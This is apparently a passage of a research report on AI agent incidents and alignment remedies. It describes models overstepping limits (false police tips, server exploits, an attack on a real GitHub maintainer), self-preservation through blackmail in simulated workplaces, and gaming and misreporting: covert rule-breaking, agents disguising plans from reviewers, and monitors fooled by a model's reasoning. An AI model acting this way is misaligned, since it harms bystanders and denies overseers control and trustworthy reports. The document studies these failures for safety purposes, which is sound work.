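Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on other models to classify the answers and actions. In September, METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement ran for eight weeks, until early November, and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by then, but it did publish two other assessments of the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on a document Anthropic wrote in August. METR's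 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the incident investigation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for that assessment, so outsiders may also find gaps in a report on the incidents.

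### Forms, websites and paid data

On October 9, Anthropic reported misbehaviour on live websites, some of them run by American government agencies. It considers these cases much less serious than the four intrusions. They include three failures that look alike to an observer but need different remedies.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It sent the police a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. Banning form submissions would close that gap, but any list of prohibitions for random webpages will have others. Most people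 would know without a rule not to invent evidence in a murder case. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the model may not have considered that a real person could read the tip, and the surest remedy is to keep such exercises off live sites.

In another test, Anthropic did tell Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It was apparently trying to obey and misjudged which step was the last. Stronger wording would not help with that, but a browser that cannot submit forms would help, and so would requiring confirmation before every submission.

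In the third failure, Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photograph had been taken. It wanted to use a local government's property map, but its tools did not let it click through webpages. It found access tokens in a settings file that the site sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. The model understood that its access was limited and treated the limit as an obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview went further after an error in a university's public analysis tool, exploiting a flaw in the university's server to run commands and finish its calculations. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report persistence. The remedies for it are limits that the software enforces, an acceptable way to leave the task unfinished, and training the model to stop when it is refused.

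One case resembles that of the models that lost their targets, in that the environment was broken and the model had no way to exit the task. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real site and submitted the real form.

Engadget's headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, fits the university case better than the property map case, where the site gave the tokens to its visitors. The Philadelphia police had a different complaint. Claude sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28. A review of old records cannot prevent an act that takes seconds, though this tip did little damage because the police system had marked it as spam.

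### Which remedy addresses which cause

The table matches the main changes that Anthropic has made since July to the causes they address.

| Change | Cause | Evidence or remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes without internet access, which staff check before each evaluation | Test machines left online by mistake | Would probably have prevented all four intrusions, but many useful agents need the internet |
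| Prompts that state the scope as an instruction | A mandate with no stated limits | Stopped Opus 4.7 in replays, but weakened within a few turns for Mythos 5 |
| A check that each task can be solved | Persistence on impossible tasks | A target can still fail during the run |
| A live monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Recklessness, whatever the reasoning behind it | Anthropic says that it catches these behaviours reliably, but gives no rate |
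| A pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments | Attempts to escape or probe during training, which nobody was watching live | Most training has resumed, with a similar monitor |
| Restricted web tools, and tests moved offline | Accidental submissions and workarounds on live sites | No published results |
| More alignment training, and repair of flawed training tasks | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Biased reasoning fell in simulations, but Anthropic found no single root cause |

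The change to the prompts affects what a model can reasonably conclude if it gets online. If a prompt falsely states "You do not have internet access", a model that reaches a real website has some reason to conclude that the website is fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the barrier fails.

A model's own account of what it is doing can also affect whether a monitor catches it. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that reviews records after the event flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Auto mode, which does not see the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's, which looked like ordinary moves in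 a hacking exercise. The monitor that reads reasoning would have caught the research model, but only because that model identified the harm in its reasoning. Developers would do well to run both kinds of monitor.

Some of the evidence on retraining comes from Mythos 5, which Anthropic trained in two versions. The first was trained on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on these it was rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The second was trained without these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic had weak evidence that the impossible tasks made the model lazy. The second version did only slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, so Anthropic released it, a decision it regrets.

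Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a broader set of such tasks. In simulated scenarios, the copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the model averaged 5.2 at the point when the copy was made. The scenarios resembled the incidents and another model scored the results, so this is better evidence of how the model reasons in tests than of what it would do on the real internet. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and says it will not accept that sort of compromise in more powerful models.

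## The UK AI Security Institute's tests: when clearer warnings did not stop the agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's agents got it through a misunderstanding with a contractor. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which the institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated company networks, where each agent had to retrieve a flag. The institute wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with the same tools, so it also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

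In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent). These rates are rough because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

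### The attack on a software project

In the worst run, after failing with the intended methods, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) explains that the model mistook a stranger's GitHub project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, and when the maintainer objected, it invented several people to vouch for the code. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when time ran out.

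The agent also sent harmful files to other people, one of whom was suspicious enough to open the code in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. The institute had no monitor watching the runs. It discovered the attack on July 28, three days after the unauthorised actions began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped all the runs within an hour.

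Mythos 5 had considered the harm beforehand. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent ruling out one method early on because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later it reasoned, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and continued the attack.

### Sixteen facts and one prohibition

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute tested what would have stopped the model by editing a summary of its earlier work. An agent on a long task produces more text than it can process at once, so the surrounding software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first replaced words such as "persona", which the original used for real people,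 with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

Mythos 5 resumed the task from there for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached a real person. The researchers ran this test 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. At each level they also asked Mythos 5 directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

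With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. A sample of that size is compatible with a true rate as low as 86 per cent, and the researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, but neither point does much to weaken the finding that the clarifications did not stop the agent.

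The testers then added a section to the notes that said "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The prohibition probably worked better than the facts because it left less to infer. An agent told that the maintainer is real must still work out that it should stop, and the model was bad at doing so in the middle of a task.

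The experiment may underestimate the effect of a well-placed prohibition. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a principal would normally put it in the instructions, not in the agent's own notes. The edited notes also contradicted themselves because they still contained the model's account of its earlier work, and Mythos 5 remarked on the contradiction in its reasoning. Even so, 3 attacks in 25 is more than a principal would hope for from an agent that had read the ban. Models that stopped also usually left in place whatever they had already done to the maintainer, so stopping was only a partial success.

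### Warnings before and after the attack begins

Anthropic published its own replays of the incident on October 23, the same day as the institute's study. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The situation alone is unlikely to explain the attack, since all four models faced it.

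An early warning helped a great deal. When Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell from 83 to 13 per cent, according to Infobae. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays. Explicit evidence that the developers were real raised that to 5 per cent.

Suppose that 100 runs reach the point where the agent could begin attacking a stranger, and that these rates carry over from one set of replays to the other. Without any warning, 83 runs begin the attack and about 81 persist. If the evidence arrives only after the attack has begun, about 79 persist. If the warning comes beforehand, 13 begin and about 13 persist. A warning therefore prevents most, but not all, of the attacks if it comes early, and stops almost none once they have begun.

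The timing may also explain why the institute's 16 clarifications were so much less effective than Anthropic's early warning. The institute intervened when the model had already settled on its plan and was about to submit the code. Anthropic blames momentum, as it did for the model's attack on the PyPI software repository. It says that after several steps, the model came to believe from its own progress notes that its approach was already validated. The institute found a similar drift when it questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The further the model got, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had seen supported this.

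### Saying one thing and doing another

Six of the seven models in the institute's main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The six also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two other Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, that were newer than Mythos 5 or close to it in age.

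When a model attacked, it often had not considered the harm. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack. A separate copy of the model answered the question, which prompted it to think about harm, so its answer does not show that the attacking copy knew it was doing harm. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

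Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, a principal learns little by asking an agent to confirm its limits before it starts work. With a few clarifications in its notes, Mythos 5 would usually have passed such a check and then attacked. A reminder just before the risky step, which worked better in Anthropic's replays of the PyPI attack, would be more useful.

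### Three explanations that need no secret aim

The institute's own instructions were partly at fault. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. The institute also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to use the internet only for downloading tools, because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions. A solvable task and a clear statement of scope would not be enough, however, because UK AISI reports that in some runs agents behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed. The difficulty of a task can explain why Mythos 5 looked for another route, but not why it kept attacking after reading that its target was a bystander.

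Mythos 5 may instead have sincerely believed that the maintainer was a simulated character. Anthropic's early warning worked, which supports this explanation, because a model that already believed it was harming a real person would have learned little from being told so. But the model's reasons for the belief were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one too. Mythos 5 also argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a responsible examiner would never let it attack a stranger, which treats the wrongness of the attack as evidence that it was permitted.

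All the invalid arguments supported continuing the attack. Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. They have only indirect evidence for this. They also note that OpenAI's models say they suspect they are in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal deployment traffic, so models could use this excuse in ordinary work too.

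Indifference to harm would explain why Mythos 5 did not consider harm in so many of the runs where it attacked. In a separate test with 100 scenarios, it held back mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. But a completely indifferent model would not have responded so strongly to Anthropic's warning about harm. Mythos 5 seems to have given some weight to other people's interests when choosing a plan, but very little after that. A combination of biased belief and neglect of harm, made worse by a difficult task, fits the results better than any of the three explanations alone.

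None of them requires a long-term aim. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stayed focused on its assigned task throughout, though the company called the deception of the maintainer a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its internal tests. The institute also thinks the model's bias served the task, while cautioning that motives are difficult to analyse. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an agent that exceeds its mandate, yet clearer instructions, the remedy that ought to suit such an agent best, did not stop it, even though it could state the limit correctly. The same remedy had completely ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown.

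### Newer models are not reliably safer

The institute ran the 100-scenario test to find out how common this behaviour is. In each scenario, the model received a hacking challenge with a stated target, and notes on earlier failures. The institute simulated everything the model could reach. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

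| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
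| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same disposition might get past the obstacles. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its available memory before the test was due to end.

GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and did much worse. The institute had published a similar result in September, in which a pre-release version of Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs and Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra had done better than Sol on OpenAI's own test of overstepping on hard or impossible tasks. A newer model may therefore do better than an older one on the developer's test and still do worse in a different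 setting.

Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs the model wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results. They were, and it might be more careful on the real internet. But the attacks were still outside its instructions, and Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated just as readily. The institute recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model claims to be in a simulation.

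The low rates for the newer Claude models, by contrast, could understate how often they would attack outside a test. Those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. Mythos 5 voiced the suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs. The institute says it cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or merely better at recognising the test.

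The institute's own remedies do not depend on the answer. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and it was able to resume most of the work. Tighter internet controls would have kept Mythos 5 away from the maintainer, but an agent whose job includes writing to strangers can't work under them. Its principal would have to rely more on monitoring and on approving messages before they are sent.

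## Blackmail and covert rule-breaking in simulated workplaces: what prohibitions and retraining achieved

Mythos 5 seems to have attacked strangers only to finish its task. To study agents that turn on their own principal, researchers have had to build situations that invite such behaviour, usually in simulated companies. Developers have since retrained models to prevent the misbehaviour found in these tests. Retraining is the main remedy for an agent with its own aims, but a model that does better on a test afterwards may have changed its aims or may only have learned how to act in that kind of test.

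### The blackmail study

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read the company's email and act without approval. In the best-known scenario, the agent has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company now has global goals and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut the agent down at 5 p.m. It also learns from other emails that Johnson is having an affair.

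According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a scenario about a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. In the most extreme scenario, most of the models prevented their own replacement by cancelling an emergency alert and leaving an executive to die.

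Anthropic varied two sources of pressure, the threat of replacement and the conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, and found that either could produce harmful behaviour without the other. *Agentic Misalignment* used large commercial models. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a replication on less capable models, gives the rates for three open models with each source of pressure removed:

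| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and goal conflict | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With neither pressure, the models read about the affair and did nothing harmful with it, so they blackmailed in response to the situation, not simply because they could. The open models needed both pressures to resort to blackmail, while the models in Anthropic's study did not.

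It is less clear whether the blackmail served the agents' assigned goal or their own survival. In the basic scenario, the agent could claim to be protecting the goal in its instructions, which would make it an extreme case of an agent exceeding its mandate. Anthropic also told some agents that their replacement would share their goal, and they still resorted to blackmail. That looks more like self-preservation, which nobody had assigned. But some of these agents reasoned that they did not trust the replacement's true intentions, so they may still have been protecting the assigned goal.

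Lawfare argues that the threat of replacement best explains the behaviour, whether or not the models have "true" intentions. The threat does seem to have triggered the behaviour, but a single scenario cannot show whether the models would pursue the same goal in other tasks.

### What prohibitions achieved

Anthropic then added explicit prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, and the blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. The agents that continued cannot have misunderstood their mandate in any ordinary sense, because the instructions prohibited what they did. Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the study, told VentureBeat that this was a failure of training. He also pointed out that the researchers had left out other safeguards, such as having a person or a second model check the agent's output.

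*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested three frontier models facing deactivation, using system prompts that stated the probability of an audit, from zero to 95 per cent. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points and the models increasingly discussed the probability in their reasoning. This suggests that they were weighing the chance of being caught, although the mention of an audit may also have reminded them of rules they already knew, as with the recording notice in Ghosh's coding experiment. A principal who relies on deterrence has to keep the agent expecting an audit.

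### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Critics objected that the scenarios pushed the models towards blackmail. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, agrees that it took effort to get models to blackmail. The researchers tried hundreds of prompts and added details until harm looked like the only option: the chief executive was unreachable, employees had already failed to persuade another executive, and the deadline was close.

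*Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the main criticisms and replies. One critic attributed the self-preservation to a line in the system prompt about the agent's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without the line. He added that prompts the team had tuned on one Claude model worked unchanged on other companies' models, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation.

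Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious" and argued, among other things, that an agent in these stories might have good reason to worry about its replacement, so resisting could be defensible. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Claude should not blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic scenario, and that such tests are meant to find situations where a model acts very badly. He agreed that more realistic tests would be better.

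Nostalgebraist then wrote new scenarios that were closer to ordinary use and gave the agent less reason to suspect wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4 still very often misbehaved to preserve itself, which Nostalgebraist found more alarming than Anthropic's results. The line about continuing to pursue goals did seem to matter in these versions, though.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on scheming more broadly. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The criticism applies to the quotations from models' reasoning that made the blackmail study famous, but less to the comparisons between conditions, which show what raises and lowers the rate of blackmail whatever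 one believes about the model's mind.

The objection is strongest when the rates are treated as forecasts. A 96 per cent blackmail rate in a fictional scenario designed to produce blackmail is almost no evidence of how often office agents will do it, and the researchers had seen no such case in real use. Hubinger's reply is enough to justify fixing the behaviour, but developers have to check that the fix works outside the scenario.

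### Training against blackmail

Anthropic's later paper *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined three possible explanations for the blackmail: training for helpfulness and harmlessness had accidentally encouraged it, training for other skills had encouraged it, or safety training had left a gap. The paper attributed the behavior mainly to the gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation with tools, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes much science fiction about dangerous AI.

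On this account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as it has learned to expect an AI in such a story to act. As evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehaviour, which would not be expected if that training were the source. Anthropic's explanation gives the critics some support, since the dramatic set-up mattered. It differs from OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion, which was that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting past their limits.

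Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the tests. They generated thousands of situations in which an agent could advance its goal unethically, kept the responses in which it declined, and trained the model to imitate them. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

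They then changed the responses but not the situations. While generating the examples, they gave the model extra instructions to think about ethics and defer to people, and they removed those instructions before training. The resulting examples, which included reasons for declining as well as the decision to decline, worked much better.

The most efficient training data, the "difficult advice" set, was quite different from the test. In this set, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude what to do, and Claude has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. A typical user might want to reach a reasonable goal by getting around some form of oversight. The table gives the results and the amount of data in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

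| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Declining in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered. Claude wrote it by drafting an answer and then revising it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

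The kinds of training data also differed in how well their effects carried over to other situations. Training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a broader automated audit, in which another model probes for many kinds of fault. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on scenarios close to the test risky because it can stop the test from revealing misbehaviour while leaving most of the problem in place.

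Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly on test-like scenarios, with similar results. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate came close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained this way. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards scored perfectly on the blackmail tests, but Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere because it was trained on similar scenarios. Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, a fault that blackmail tests would not have found.

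Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The effect lasted through later reinforcement learning, though Kutasov and colleagues tested this only with training aimed at harmlessness.

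The models improved on scenarios unlike anything in the new data, which is fairly good evidence that the better methods changed something more general than test behaviour. It is still unclear whether they changed an aim. If the gap explanation is right, the models may have had no settled aim to change and may only have fallen into a role. Even after the training on documents, models had learned a description of Claude's character without fully adopting it. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5.

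Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Developers have other tools for that problem, such as inoculation prompting. The original tests cover only a few kinds of harm. In a follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person to act for them.

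### Training models not to act covertly

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research measured covert actions: lying, withholding information, deliberately breaking rules, and deliberately doing badly on tests. They chose these because they did not think the models of the time could carry out full schemes.

Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* outlines how the researchers applied it:

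1. They wrote a specification with principles such as taking no covert actions and being open with people without being asked.
2. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, to teach it to consider the specification in its chain of thought.
3. They used reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit.
4. They included examples of ordinary requests that the model should accept, so that it would not become too cautious to be useful.

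The researchers then ran 26 tests in more than 180 environments, most of them well outside the training material. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

Some of the remaining failures are hard to explain by ignorance of the rules. In some runs, the model cited the specification correctly and acted covertly anyway. In others, it misquoted the specification to justify itself or claimed that it needed to deceive someone to reach its stated goal. Mythos 5 later also stated the limit correctly and gave a bad argument for crossing it.

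One experiment comes closer than any other to testing whether retraining removes an aim, because the researchers knew what the aim was. They gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5" and then applied alignment training. The training made the sabotage less frequent but did not eliminate it, and prompts written to provoke it brought it back. The result does not transfer directly to goals that develop by accident, which may be easier or harder to remove than implanted ones. But it shows that a model can behave well on most tests after retraining and still keep the disposition that the training was supposed to remove.

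Covert actions also increased again when the researchers took a model with the safety training and trained it further for performance alone, and the model referred to the specification less often. This is compatible with Anthropic's more encouraging result, which came from further training on harmlessness. The performance result is more relevant in practice because developers keep training their models to complete difficult tasks.

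### How far awareness of testing explains the gains

Models in the anti-scheming study often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the training made these statements more explicit. So the covert actions might have become rarer because the models recognised more of the tests.

The researchers checked this by editing the model's chain of thought. Covert actions increased when they removed its remarks about being tested and decreased when they added such remarks, so awareness of the test affected behaviour. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* raises the concern that this awareness can suppress visible scheming without changing the underlying aims.

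Anthropic had found the same kind of difference in the blackmail study, when it asked Claude Opus 4 to judge whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs it judged real and 6.5 per cent of those it judged a test. These figures are weaker evidence of cause because Anthropic sorted the runs by the model's own judgement, and a model inclined to blackmail might also be inclined to believe the scenario.

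They are still useful for estimating how misleading a test could be. Suppose a model blackmails at exactly those two rates and at first recognises 20 per cent of its tests. Its measured blackmail rate is 0.2 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 55.1, or about 45 per cent. If retraining does nothing except teach it to recognise 90 per cent of its tests, the measured rate falls to 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1, or about 11 per cent. Blackmail would appear to have fallen by three quarters, although the model would be just as dangerous whenever it thought the situation was real.

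On the same figures, the model would still have a rate of 6.5 per cent if it recognised every test. Anthropic reached 1 per cent with its best training data, so that training probably did more than help the model recognise tests, though the result came from a different model and a different mix of tests. To separate the two effects, a developer could compare the rates before and after training only in runs where the model did not suspect a test.

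Identifying those runs is difficult, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down, or respond to monitoring without suspecting a test. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) examined a model trained as an example of oversight-dependent behaviour. On a third-party benchmark, its reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in at most 1 per cent of episodes, compared with 6 to 23 per cent for the original model and a control. A developer who looked only for remarks about tests would have found less cause for concern in this model than in an ordinary one.

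Reading the chain of thought also has limits. The Decoder reports that the models in the anti-scheming study used odd private vocabulary, such as "watchers" for human overseers, and that some reasoned to the right action and then took a different one. OpenAI and Apollo warned that training that makes reasoning less transparent could hide misalignment instead of removing it.

### Automated researchers and ten measurable faults

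By 2026, developers could use AI for part of the search for better training methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that designed training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and flattery. The agents trained small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

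For each fault, five agents read the research literature, proposed methods and wrote the code. A monitor checked the code, each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents then read each other's results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If training raised a model's honesty from 40 to 91 per cent of cases, the score would be (91 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 85 per cent. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise a type of average that falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This made it harder to succeed by specialising in one test.

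The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which fits Anthropic's experience with test-like blackmail scenarios. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers 20 per cent. The agents had an advantage because they could keep revising their methods, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours and could not see how their ideas performed.

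The training may have weakened instruction-following. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by roughly 10 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the check on general ability. But if rises and falls had been equally likely and independent, all ten scores would have fallen only about once in a thousand times.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents retested the same model, hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating.

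In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model's score on a simulated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

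These results make retraining much easier for faults that a developer can already measure. They help less with hidden aims, because the agents need a benchmark to improve on, and nobody has one for a goal that the model conceals. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare faults as a limit of the method. They also did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks, the kind of training that undid some of the anti-scheming work.

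### The model that OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the scope of its tasks without checking with the user. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name.

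The scope problem suggests an agent that exceeds its mandate. The false accounts are more ambiguous, because an agent might give them either to hide an aim of its own or only to make its work look complete. OpenAI has published too little to tell which is more likely.

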